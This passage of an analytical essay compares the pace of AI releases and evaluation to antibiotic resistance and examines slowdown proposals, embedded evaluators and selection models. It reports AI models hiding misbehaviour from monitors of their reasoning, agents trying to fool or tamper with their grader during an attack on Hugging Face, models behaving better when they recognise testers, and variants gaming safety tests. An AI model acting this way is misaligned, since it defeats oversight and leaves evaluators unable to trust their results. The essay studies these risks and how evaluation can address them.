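The EU took about eight months from proposal to law to postpone its high-risk dates, well under three years, but many companies wanted the postponement and it mostly affected duties that hadn't begun. Repealing a rule may take much longer once companies have hired staff to comply with it and authorities have staff to enforce it. The calculation also leaves out irreversible harm. If waiting a year might allow a catastrophe, legislators may reasonably act on much weaker evidence.

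The argument for waiting depends mainly on learning something in the meantime. But a year may produce many small studies of models no longer on sale without answering legislators' question. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that governments should therefore use policy to obtain evidence instead of waiting for enough to appear. It quotes an account of early research on the ozone hole and global warming, in which scientists predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and the predictions gave people a reason to look for it.

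Rules that require companies to report incidents, keep records and let outsiders test their models are the easiest to defend early, because they will only have added some paperwork if the fears behind them prove exaggerated. If the fears prove justified, legislators deciding on stricter rules will have records covering several generations of models, including those the developer has already switched off.

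## Does the comparison with antibiotic resistance hold?

Doctors have faced a similar difference in speed since the 1940s. Bacteria can multiply many times in a day, while a new antibiotic takes years to develop. The comparison is useful, but resistance has a cause that is mostly absent when AI models are judged too late, so tests and rules may not fail in the same way.

### How bacteria become resistant

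An antibiotic kills bacteria or stops them growing, often by blocking a process they need, such as building cell walls. In a large infection, a few bacteria may already have a mutation that protects them. Suppose ten in a billion are resistant. The drug kills the rest, leaving the ten with all the food and space. If they double every hour and nothing else stops them, they will number a billion again in about 27 hours, and almost all will be resistant. The patient's immune system usually clears the few survivors, which is why most treatments work. But doctors treat millions of patients, and sometimes the survivors multiply and spread to other people. Many bacteria can also pass resistance genes directly to bacteria near them.

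The first ten bacteria were already resistant before exposure to the drug. The drug raised their share from one in a hundred million to nearly all, which is a very clear case of selection.

*The Landscape of Antibiotic Resistance* (Rosenblatt-Farrell, 2009) recounts that Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in 1945 that misuse would select for resistant bacteria. Within six years of penicillin's introduction, most *Staphylococcus* samples from British hospitals were resistant to it. In tuberculosis, doctors reported resistance to streptomycin within two years and to most later drugs within five to ten, according to *Evolution of Mycobacterium tuberculosis drug resistance in the genomic era*. Researchers who studied genomes from a South African outbreak found that the strain had gained its resistance mutations one after another over 50 years, broadly in the order doctors had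 introduced the drugs.

Other bacteria have stayed treatable. *Exceptions to the rule*, the study of 182 combinations of a pathogen and a class of drug that produced the hospital figure, points out that penicillin has cured syphilis since 1944. Lyme disease, brucellosis and chlamydia also remain treatable despite long histories of drug use. Earlier research had mostly looked at bacteria in which resistance was already widespread, so the famous cases make resistance seem more inevitable than it is. All these bacteria reproduce far faster than people develop drugs, so the difference in speed can't by itself explain why some became resistant and others didn't.

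### Is resistance arriving sooner?

Resistance seems to appear sooner against newer drugs than it did against older ones. Witzany, Bonhoeffer and Rolff (2020), in *Is antimicrobial resistance evolution accelerating?*, plotted often-cited figures for the time from each drug's introduction to the first recorded resistance. The time was shorter for newer drugs among both antibiotics and antifungals. The year of introduction accounted for 29% of the variation in that time among 18 antibiotics and 60% among 15 antifungals.

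They then tried to trace the figures to the original publications but couldn't verify many of the antibiotic sources. They concluded that the available data do not support the trend for antibiotics, though it may be real. For antifungals, the trend remained among the 14 drugs whose sources they could trace, and the year of introduction accounted for 40% of the variation.

Even a real trend could have several causes. Doctors and farmers use more antibiotics than they once did, but Witzany and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because doctors keep some of the newer ones in reserve and use them sparingly. People may also look harder for resistance now. The records give the year somebody detected resistance, and resistance to the oldest drugs may have gone unnoticed for years. The researchers say it would be reassuring if this were the whole explanation. Similarly, if evaluators find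 faults in AI models sooner after each release, the cause may be worse models or better evaluation.

A third explanation is that many newer drugs are variations on older ones, so a mutation that protects bacteria against the old drug may also protect them against the new one. Biologists call this *cross-resistance*. It is hard to avoid even when developers try. They designed the antibiotic daptomycin with resistance in mind, but resistance to it was recorded two years after its introduction.

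### Why so few new drugs arrive

The World Health Organization (WHO) collects figures on antibiotic resistance from over 100 countries. In 2023, one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections was resistant to treatment (Pan American Health Organization [PAHO], 2025, *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide*). Between 2018 and 2023, resistance rose in more than 40% of the combinations of bacteria and drugs that WHO tracked, typically by 5 to 15% a year (Mishra, 2025, *Antibiotic resistance surges globally, UN health agency warns*).

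These figures have gaps, since 48% of countries sent WHO no data for 2023, and only 36% had a national laboratory that could test for resistance in all the bacteria and fungi WHO monitors. Medicine also has an evaluation lag, even after eighty years of dealing with resistance. When WHO officials spoke about resistance on 16 November 2026, their latest global figure was still the one for 2023, according to The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns*.

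WHO's *Antimicrobial resistance* counts 90 antibacterial products in clinical trials in 2025, down from 97 in 2023. It classes 15 as innovative, and only five of the 90 work against any of the bacteria it ranks as most critical. Regulators authorised 17 new drugs against priority bacteria between July 2017 and 15 February 2025, the cutoff date given in WHO's *Analysis of antibacterial agents in clinical and preclinical development* (2025). Two of the 17 were from a new chemical class. A new drug was therefore authorised about every five months but a new class only about every four years, so the shortage is mainly of drugs that differ from the ones bacteria already resist.

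Developing an antibiotic often takes more than ten years, partly for biological reasons. A developer has to find a compound that kills bacteria without harming the patient, then test it in several rounds of human trials. More money can speed up some of these steps, but it can't make patients recover or develop side effects any sooner.

The rest is largely economic. Taking a blood-pressure pill every day for twenty years uses about 7,300 pills, while an infection may need ten days of treatment. Doctors also hold back the best new antibiotics to delay resistance, so a drug can be very valuable to medicine and still sell badly. CIDRAP's *Report highlights ‘spots of progress’ in a challenging landscape for new antibiotics* says that large research companies had 92 candidates in development in 2021 and have 60 now. Most of the companies doing early research have fewer than 50 employees.

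Biology largely determines how late each drug arrives, while money largely determines how many there are. If development takes twelve years and companies start ten promising projects a year, each drug arrives twelve years late, but ten can still arrive every year, minus any that fail. Similarly, more doctors would let the hospital group test every new model, but each result would still come late. An evaluator that falls further behind with every release may therefore have a funding problem, which faster methods would only partly solve.

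### Influenza vaccines are late on schedule

Influenza viruses also change faster than people can respond, so public health agencies update the vaccine on a fixed timetable. WHO's experts meet every February to choose the strains for the northern hemisphere's next winter, and every September to choose those for the southern hemisphere (WHO, *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines*, 2026). Because manufacturers need at least six months to make the vaccine, the experts have to predict which viruses will be common by winter, using samples that laboratories collect throughout the year.

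The prediction for the winter of 2025–26 was poor. WHO published its *Recommendations announced for influenza vaccine composition* (2025) around the start of March 2025. A new variant of the H3N2 virus, subclade K, emerged in August, according to WHO's surveillance summary as reported by ReachMD. Researchers first described it in October, after manufacturers had made and distributed that season's vaccine, so people received a vaccine that didn't match subclade K well, according to CIDRAP's *WHO updates all 3 viral strains*.

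| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1 March 2025 | WHO chooses strains for the northern winter of 2025–26 |
| August 2025 | Subclade K emerges |
| 26 September 2025 | WHO chooses strains for the southern winter of 2026 |
| October 2025 | Researchers first report subclade K |
| 27 February 2026 | WHO changes all three strains for the northern winter of 2026–27 |
| Late summer or autumn 2026 | Northern vaccination campaigns begin with the new strains |

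The September meeting came a few weeks too early to take subclade K into account. The H3N2 viruses in WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2025) were collected in 2024, as their names show. By February, subclade K had spread so widely that WHO updated its recommendation in response, as Health Policy Watch's *WHO Updates Flu Vaccine in Response to Rapid Spread of New Variant* reports. In the northern hemisphere, about a year passed between the variant's emergence and the first vaccines chosen with it in mind.

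A year is a long delay for a virus that can spread around the world in a few months. But the delay doesn't keep growing, because the experts meet on schedule whether or not anyone has raised an alarm, and manufacturers can change the strains without inventing a new vaccine. A wrong choice usually means one bad season. There is no such routine for replacing antibiotics, so doctors may go on using a failing one for years until somebody develops another.

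### A population that chases a moving target

Biologists have a standard model of what happens when conditions keep changing, called the *moving-optimum model*. In this model, a trait has a best value that moves a little each generation. Michael Lynch and Russell Lande analysed the model in the 1990s, and Michael Kopp and Sebastian Matuszewski later reviewed it and its extensions.

Suppose birds raise the most chicks if they lay their eggs just before the insects hatch, and a warming climate makes the insects hatch earlier every year. Birds that lay early leave more offspring, so the average laying date gets earlier too. The further the average is from the best date, the stronger the selection:

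change per generation = (G ÷ V) × gap

G is the heritable variation in laying date, measured as a variance. V describes how forgiving the environment is, with a large V meaning that a bird can be several days late without losing many chicks. At first the insects pull ahead, and the gap widens. This strengthens selection until the birds' average moves as fast as the best date does. If the best date moves by k days per generation, the gap settles at

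steady lag = k × V ÷ G

With k = 0.1, V = 20 and G = 1, the birds end up permanently two days late. They survive as long as the lost chicks don't outweigh the population's capacity to grow. If a perfectly timed population would grow at a rate r, the fastest change the birds can keep up with is

critical rate = G × √(2r ÷ V)

For r = 0.4 this is 0.2 days per generation, at which point the birds are four days late and their population has stopped growing. If the insects move any faster, the bird population shrinks until it dies out. The formulas assume that the birds never run short of heritable variation, but a real population may.

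In this model, the population lags behind its environment, whereas in drug development the environment lags behind the population. The drugs stay much the same while the bacteria change, which gives the bacteria time to become very well adapted to them. A slow environment therefore helps the bacteria, as it helps the birds, but with bacteria the result is bad for us.

Either version could describe AI, depending on what counts as the environment. If it is a fixed test, models have plenty of time to adapt to it. If it is what users need, and their needs keep changing, rapid releases should help models keep up, provided that somebody selects for those needs in every generation. The evaluators in the earlier example can judge only four of a developer's 24 releases a year, or one generation in six. In the bird example, selecting that rarely would increase the steady lag from 2 days to 12, measured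 just before each round of selection. Birds that late would die out, but people would keep using AI models for their price and speed, even though the models would be six times as far from what the evaluators wanted. This applies only to improvement that comes from selection, and developers can also improve models by design.

### What the comparison claims about AI

Applied to AI, the comparison with antibiotic resistance makes four claims:

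1. AI models form a population that changes from one release to the next.
2. Tests, rules and users' choices are the environment that selects among them.
3. People renew this environment more slowly than developers renew the models.
4. So models escape the tests and rules, as bacteria escape antibiotics.

Models form a population, but the number of distinct variants is small. In an infection of a billion bacteria, a mutation that occurs once in a million will probably turn up about a thousand times. A one-in-a-million accident would almost certainly not turn up among the 27 variants that Meta tested before Llama 4. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) gets a much larger population by counting "AI instances", each of which is enough computing power to run one copy of a reference model. By that measure a popular model is a very large population, and OpenAI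 reported running about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematics problem. But copies with the same weights have the same inherited traits, so 10,000 of them provide no more variants to select from than one does.

Tests, rules and users are part of an AI model's environment, as in the comparison, but they don't all work like a drug. A drug kills bacteria directly, while an evaluation has an effect only if people act on it, and their choices also depend on price, speed and style.

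It is also mostly true that people renew the environment slowly, as the EU did with the AI Act. But how quickly people renew a selector differs from how quickly it acts. An antibiotic takes years to replace, but it acts on bacteria within hours or days, so its response time, in the terms used for AI models, is very short. A medical trial that reports on a model 21 months after the model's release, however, is itself slow to act.

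| Selector | Time it needs to act | How long people use it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic | Hours or days | Often decades | Resistance |
| A benchmark that a developer runs on every variant | Hours or days | Often a year or more | High scores, with or without the ability |
| A trial of a medical AI model | Often more than a year | Usually once | Little effect on which current models survive |

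Antibiotic resistance spreads because the drug gives resistant bacteria an enormous advantage in every round of treatment. If nobody acts on a finding until the model has been replaced, models with the fault do just as well as models without it, and hiding the fault doesn't help either. Even if the fault spreads by drift, the claim that models escape selection fails for late judgements, because these exert hardly any selection.

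This affects how people should respond. Doctors slow resistance by using antibiotics less often, but if evaluators tested models less often for fear of teaching them to pass the tests, their judgements would come even later.

### When a test works like a drug

The comparison fits much better when developers use one quick test on every variant and keep using it for a long time. Suppose a developer has 100 variants. Fifteen pass a safety test because they are safe, five pass because they have learned a trick that works on the test, and 80 fail. Discarding the failures raises the share of safe variants from 15% to 75%, but it also raises the share that rely on the trick from 5% to 25%, and repeating the test won't separate the two groups.

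The mix of variants then depends on which kind is easier to produce. If each new round produces twice as many tricksters per parent as safe variants, the ratio of safe variants to tricksters goes from 3 to 1 at the start to 3 to 8 after three rounds. Nearly three quarters of the variants are then tricksters, and every variant passes the test. The trick would have given them no advantage if the developer had used the test only once, or had received the results too late to use them.

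There is experimental evidence that training can have this effect. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which developers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but learned to hide it. This closely resembles resistance, because the penalty acted promptly and repeatedly on a sign of the fault, not on the fault itself. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, much of their activity was likewise aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. But this happened during a single evaluation, so it doesn't show that selection had made successive versions of the agents better at it.

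Cross-resistance also has a counterpart in benchmarks. If evaluators replace a set of multiple-choice questions with a new set of the same kind, tricks that worked on the old set will probably work on the new one. WHO judges whether an antibiotic is innovative by asking whether it has a new target, works in a new way, belongs to a new class or avoids known cross-resistance. A similar standard would be useful for benchmarks, because a test can have entirely new questions and still be the same kind of test.

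### What developers can foresee

Bacteria can't prepare for a drug that no one has used yet, except by luck. The strain in the South African outbreak, for example, acquired its resistance mutations in roughly the order in which it was exposed to the drugs. An AI developer, by contrast, can read a proposed law or guess what next year's benchmark will measure, and change its models before the law is passed or the benchmark is released.

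Companies can prepare for a rule before it applies, which makes slow rules more effective than the comparison suggests. The EU's duties for high-risk uses start in December 2027, but a company that sells software for screening job applicants may redesign it in 2026 to be ready. The rule then affects models a year before any authority can enforce it. This only happens if companies expect the date to hold. When the EU postponed these duties, companies that had prepared early gained little from doing so, and some may wait longer next time.

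Developers who foresee a test can prepare for it by fixing the fault it looks for or by training the model to do well on that kind of test. Which they do depends partly on whether they want the same thing as the testers. Developers often do, unlike bacteria, which don't benefit from curing the patient. A company that sells a model for drafting discharge letters loses customers if the letters are wrong, so it has its own reasons to want an accurate test. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to run its own tests for sycophancy.

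The shared interest is weaker for harms that fall on somebody else or that nobody can trace to the product. If poor letters send patients back to hospital six months later, the developer may never hear of it. Developers are therefore least likely to share the testers' aims when the testers need the longest to reach a judgement.

### How accurate human judgement has to be

Lo and Zhao's model of humans and AI can be used to estimate how accurate human choices must be before they favour good behaviour. In the model, an AI instance is either *aligned*, meaning that it provides a service to humans and copies itself less as a result, or *self-directed*, meaning that it puts everything into copying itself. Each generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. Occasionally a shock, such as a failure of shared infrastructure, hits every instance in a lineage at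 once, and humans decide which ones to restore.

Humans restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. Lo and Zhao call s the *targeting accuracy*. It is 0.5 if humans choose blindly and 1 if they never make a mistake. Being aligned costs a fraction c of an instance's output in normal times, but increases its chance of restoration after a shock, much as an insurance premium does. If shocks occur with probability p per generation, and AI systems can't restore themselves, the share of aligned behaviour that selection favours is

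aligned share = p ÷ c − (1 − p)(1 − s) ÷ (2s − 1)

with negative results counting as zero and results above 1 counting as 1. The table uses a shock in one generation out of 50 and a cost of 10%.

| Targeting accuracy | Aligned share that selection favours |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 95% | 15% |
| 90% | 8% |
| 85% or less | 0% |

Even when humans restore the right instances 85% of the time, their choices don't favour alignment at all. Alignment puts instances at a disadvantage in every generation, and shocks are too rare for the benefit of being restored to make up for it. The other 15% of the time, humans restore self-directed instances, which have no such disadvantage. Lo and Zhao also find that alignment disappears, however accurate the humans are, once AI systems can restore themselves about a fifth as well as humans can.

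Lo and Zhao don't model late judgements, but their formula can be used to estimate the effect. Suppose humans judge each model with 95% accuracy, but only after its successor has replaced it. If the old judgement applies to the successor half the time and is no better than a coin toss otherwise, the accuracy for the current model is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% = 72.5%. That is far below the 85.5% needed for any alignment in this example, so selection would favour only self-directed behaviour, even though the evaluators judge each model as accurately as before.

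The threshold is much less strict if humans also reward good behaviour in normal times, for example with more use or more money. Selection favours full alignment when

(2s − 1) × reward ≥ cost

If judgements are 72.5% accurate, a reward worth about 22% of an instance's normal output is enough to offset a 10% loss of output. Fairly inaccurate judgements can therefore work if people act on them all the time, but judgements must be nearly perfect if a rescue comes only once in 50 generations.

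Punishing bad behaviour more severely is less reliable. Lo and Zhao consider evaluators who make mistakes 10% of the time and reduce the copying of any instance they judge to be self-directed. Real compliance reduces an instance's output by 10%, and faking it well enough to fool the evaluators reduces it by 15%. With a penalty of 30%, compliant instances do best. With a penalty of 90%, fakers do best, because the evaluators sometimes punish compliant instances by mistake and never punish fakers. Compliant instances do best only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. If the evaluators halved their error rate to 5%, even the most severe penalty would favour compliance over faking.

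This is the part of the model that most resembles antibiotic resistance, but it depends on how much of a disadvantage the model assigns to faking and to real compliance. If faking carried the smaller disadvantage, no penalty would work. Lo and Zhao say that their thresholds are theoretical conditions and that the quantities behind them are hard to estimate. When they drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative, selection favoured some alignment in 7.9% of them. Restricting the draws to high targeting accuracy raised this to 48.5%. These figures are not real-world probabilities, but the large difference suggests that accuracy matters a great deal in the model.

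In Lo and Zhao's model, judging AI systems accurately also takes resources. If everybody shares the benefit equally, humans who leave the work to others do better, until nobody does it. Lo and Zhao describe this as evolution among humans over generations, which is hard to take literally, but the same incentive affects companies and governments within a single budget year. The market for antibiotics has a similar problem, because a new drug kept in reserve protects everyone but earns its maker little. The comparison with antibiotic resistance may hold up better in its economics than in its biology.

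### Many generations, little change

Fast turnover does not guarantee fast adaptation. Lo and Zhao simulated what happens after humans stop controlling which AI systems can copy themselves. They started with equal numbers of 101 types, ranging from fully self-directed to fully aligned. For 40 generations, humans penalised self-directed behaviour and rewarded aligned behaviour. When the penalty and reward ended, selection began to favour a lower aligned share, between 20% and 48% in the three cases they tried.

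The population moved slowly towards the favoured share. Over the first 50 generations after control ended, the aligned share still averaged at least 87%. The median time to come within five percentage points of the favoured share ranged from 600 to 2,200 generations. At the Opus line's recent pace, that would be about 100 to 360 years.

A favoured type spreads slowly when it grows only slightly faster than its rival. If it starts out a thousand times rarer and grows half a percent faster per generation, it needs about 1,400 generations to catch up. Resistant bacteria have a far larger advantage. If each round of treatment kills 99% of the susceptible bacteria and none of the resistant ones, a resistant minority of one in a hundred million catches up in four rounds. Bacteria adapt quickly to antibiotics because they reproduce quickly and because the drug kills nearly all their competitors.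 AI models would be replaced quickly but without comparably strong selection if nobody judged them in time, or if the judgements had little effect on which models people kept.

Slow selection can preserve good traits as well as bad ones. If humans made a population well behaved and then lost control of it, it would stay well behaved for a long time and look safer than it would eventually become. Selection can also be faster. In another of Lo and Zhao's examples, where alignment carries a 5% disadvantage per generation and no offsetting benefit, the ratio of fully aligned to fully self-directed instances falls by a factor of 13 in 50 generations, or about eight years at the same pace.

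The simulation also covers only selection among types that exist from the start, and nobody in it redesigns a model. Real developers redesign their models at every release, and one change in training, such as the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, can alter a model's behaviour more than centuries of weak selection would.

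## Ways to bring the two speeds closer

If a harm takes six months to appear, more effort won't make it appear sooner. But developers can wait longer between releases, evaluators can start earlier, and companies can keep old models on sale after new ones arrive. Researchers can also design studies whose results still apply after the model has changed. These measures differ a lot in cost, and several do little about harms that are rare or slow to appear.

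### Longer gaps between releases

The hospital group in the earlier examples needs 84 days to judge a model, and Anthropic has released a new Opus every 60 days on average. If Anthropic released one every 84 days instead, the hospital group's lag ratio would fall from 1.4 to 1. A selector who has to watch patients for six months and then needs a month to act would want releases about 210 days apart, three and a half times the current gap.

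Support for slowing down grew during 2026. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would back a pause if several well-resourced companies in several countries stopped under the same conditions. An open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July. Anthropic's chief executive took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he argued that companies should improve their models more slowly, to allow time to make the models safe and for outside evaluators to confirm it. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models then were too weak to show researchers how capable ones go wrong. He says an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

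If the next model has to wait for a judgement, the lag ratio can't exceed 1 for anything the judgement covers. But somebody has to choose what it covers, and a company that waits for its security tests can still release a model long before anyone knows whether the model's discharge letters cause patients to be readmitted to hospital.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Releases did not slow immediately. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. Fable 5.2 followed in November, 69 days after Fable 5.1, compared with a previous gap of 84 days.

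Anthropic then went further and delayed pre-training its next model from November until at least January, Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. More than 100 employees are moving to safety work, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

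Spread over five Opus releases, a single six-week delay raises the average gap only from 60 days to 68. The pause in releases could matter more. If no new Opus appears before 15 December, a twelve-week study begun the day Opus 5.5 came out will have finished before the next Opus arrives. That has not been possible with any Opus model since 4.5.

### What slowing down costs, and who can check it

The usual objection is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. Investors didn't seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other factors can also affect a single day's price.

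Google kept releasing models, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of a hostile article, counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If Anthropic slows down, a hospital that has built its software around Claude gets more time to judge each model, but a buyer who always wants the best model from any company gets hardly any extra time.

A slowdown is also hard to enforce, because rivals have to be able to see that a company has slowed down. Anthropic accepted in June that a pause would need a credible way to show this, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he didn't think the company's call was genuine.

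Some of Anthropic's other decisions support that suspicion. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of them drawn up by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. It includes deals for $500 billion of computing and the company's decision to drop its promise to stop on its own if it can't show that its models are safe enough. Amodei responded by listing costly decisions that count against the suspicion, such as delaying Mythos. Both lists can be accurate, because a company can hold back one model while building the capacity to make the next ones faster.

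In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now calls for a law that would, among other things, require testing and limit how far AI systems may build their own successors. He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. The startup founder Brivael Le Pogam objects that such a law would depend entirely on the regulator, and that large companies with many lawyers would end up writing the rules. The government's suspension of Fable 5 illustrates his first concern, since officials acted on evidence that nobody outside could check.

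### Turnover inside companies

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research objected that models can do harm before release. Slower releases may also leave development inside companies unchanged. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, said research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

If a company released models less often but kept developing them internally at the same pace, each public model would differ more from the one before. Suppose a study keeps 80% of its accuracy from one internal generation to the next. If the company releases only every third generation, a study of one public model keeps 0.8³, or 51%, of its accuracy for the next. The longer interval gives evaluators more time to finish but makes their results less useful for the next model.

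Faster progress also makes each release a bigger step. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed staff and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI. If so, the models now improve as much at those tasks in 60 days as they did in 120 days then. To bring the steps back to their earlier size, Anthropic would have to halve the time between releases, which would give evaluators half as long to judge each model.

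One of Anthropic's new rules applies before release and requires a newly trained model that advances the frontier to wait 14 days before it helps with research on later models, although it may do safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, according to Freedom Bunker. METR needs one to two weeks or more to measure a time horizon, so 14 days may be enough for one measurement. Ninety days would cover the hospital's twelve-week study but would end three months too early to catch a harm that takes six months to appear.

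The wait also doesn't stop employees from designing the next model themselves or with help from an older one. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic while pre-training is on hold. The rule therefore slows only one route to the next model, though it may be the most important one if AI is behind much of the recent acceleration, as METR's researchers believe.

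### Faster and earlier tests

Evaluators can also narrow the gap by working faster. An automated test for a known fault, such as sycophancy, takes only hours to run and costs little to repeat, so the lag ratio for that fault is close to zero.

But models may behave differently when they recognise a tester. In August 2026, researchers at the non-profit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who seemed to be asking. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the models' answers tended to be more cautious when the person appeared to work at an AI company. The effects were small on average. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones do not.

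Running more tests doesn't correct for a model behaving better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in one use out of 1,000 but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. Testers will find a rate of about one in 10,000. Ten times as many tests would make that estimate more precise, but it would still be about a tenth of the true rate.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants evaluators to sample what models do when they don't detect that they are being observed. Steinhardt doubts that random samples are enough, because they can't reveal a new problem before it happens. Samples of ordinary use can show whether a test result holds outside the test, and a designed test can look for something that no user has yet asked the model to do.

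Evaluators can also test the copies of a model that a developer saves during training, instead of waiting for the finished one. Amodei's September plan would let outsiders assess the training process as well as the finished model. According to UA.News, he now also wants companies to assess the risks before each new training run and before they use a model internally. These earlier assessments address Hobbhahn's objection better than a delay before release does.

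Evaluators who test a model before its training ends have to repeat much of the work, because later training can remove a fault or introduce one. Testing can itself cause harm, as the July attack on Hugging Face showed. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that earlier tests, monitoring and tighter isolation all help, but that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders.

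### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company on behalf of an outside organisation, with access similar to an employee's. This can save time because the evaluator can start before a release. If a twelve-week evaluation starts eight weeks before release, it ends four weeks after, and the lag ratio for the Opus line falls from 1.4 to about 0.5.

Embedded evaluators can also see what a company would leave out of its own reports. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) points to Amodei's admission that Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models but still chooses "what to include and omit". According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express), Amodei says insiders can check the "nuts and bolts", meaning whether a company follows the practices it describes.

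Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted information. Newer evaluators have stricter terms, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

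Chiodo and Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, think the arrangement will make evaluators too sympathetic. Chiodo says they get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays and find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. Edwards calls it "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". These friendships start when evaluators talk to staff, but Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none.

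Amodei's precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, which shows that companies can tolerate permanent inspectors. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get teams of examiners whose members rotate. Rotation limits friendships between examiners and staff, but a team of six has few people to rotate. Krell also expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

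The two sides disagree more sharply about redaction. Amodei's plan lets Anthropic remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary. Chiodo says a company that reserves this right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety", and Edwards expects redactions to be political and commercial decisions. Amodei answers that Anthropic could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. That rule protects findings that are only unfavourable, but if a secret training method causes a dangerous fault, the company can still remove the finding because it is proprietary.

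The companies' first negotiating positions give the critics some support. As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people quoted in The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports. METR's right to challenge redactions is a useful protection because readers will at least know when something important is missing, though not what it is.

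Funding is another weak point. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate, but it pays the consulting firm Accenture to do this work. Both expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Although Accenture is large enough to lose one client, the team that evaluates Anthropic may depend on its money.

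METR can publish a warning about a model, but Anthropic can still release it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports embedded evaluators but worries that outside audits will have no "teeth", and thinks the access has already fallen short of the original promise. A regulator that could block a release would give such warnings force, but would also bring the political risks that Le Pogam describes.

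### Keeping old models available

Longer overlap doesn't make judgements faster, but it lets a hospital whose verdict arrives late stay with the model it has studied.

Developers could also help by giving longer notice before they switch a model off. Anthropic promises at least 60 days, and ChatGPT users got 15 days for GPT-4o. If the hospital got 60 days' notice and began its twelve-week study of the replacement that same day, it would lose the old model 24 days before the study ended. Four months' notice would cover the study and leave about five weeks to change contracts or look for another supplier.

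Keeping models on sale ties up computing capacity. A company that releases a model every 60 days and sells each for a year has about six on offer at any time. Anthropic had about that many Opus models on offer in December. If the company sold each for two years, it would have about twelve. Even a model with few users needs machines kept ready to run it, so the cost per user rises as customers leave. A developer could charge more for old models, but this would favour rich customers over careful ones.

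In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. A stored model doesn't help a hospital that needs letters written today. But if patients' outcomes reveal a fault two years later, researchers could run the stored model beside the current one to see whether it has the same fault. They would need Anthropic's permission, because the promise does not include access to the weights.

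Old models can also have weaker safeguards. An attacker can choose whichever model on sale is easiest to misuse, so each extra model gives attackers another chance to find a weakness. If each of six models independently had a 10% chance of a serious weakness, there would be a 47% chance that at least one had it. Real models from one developer share many safeguards, so their weaknesses are less independent. The developer can put new filters around an old model, which reduces the danger but changes the product. The hospital would then have to check that the filters don't block letters about overdoses or infections.

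Keeping an old model available to most users for a year after its replacement is released seems worth the drawbacks, with earlier withdrawal if somebody finds a serious danger. After that, restricting access to evaluators would preserve much of the scientific value while giving attackers much less opportunity to exploit the model.

### Studies in which the model can change

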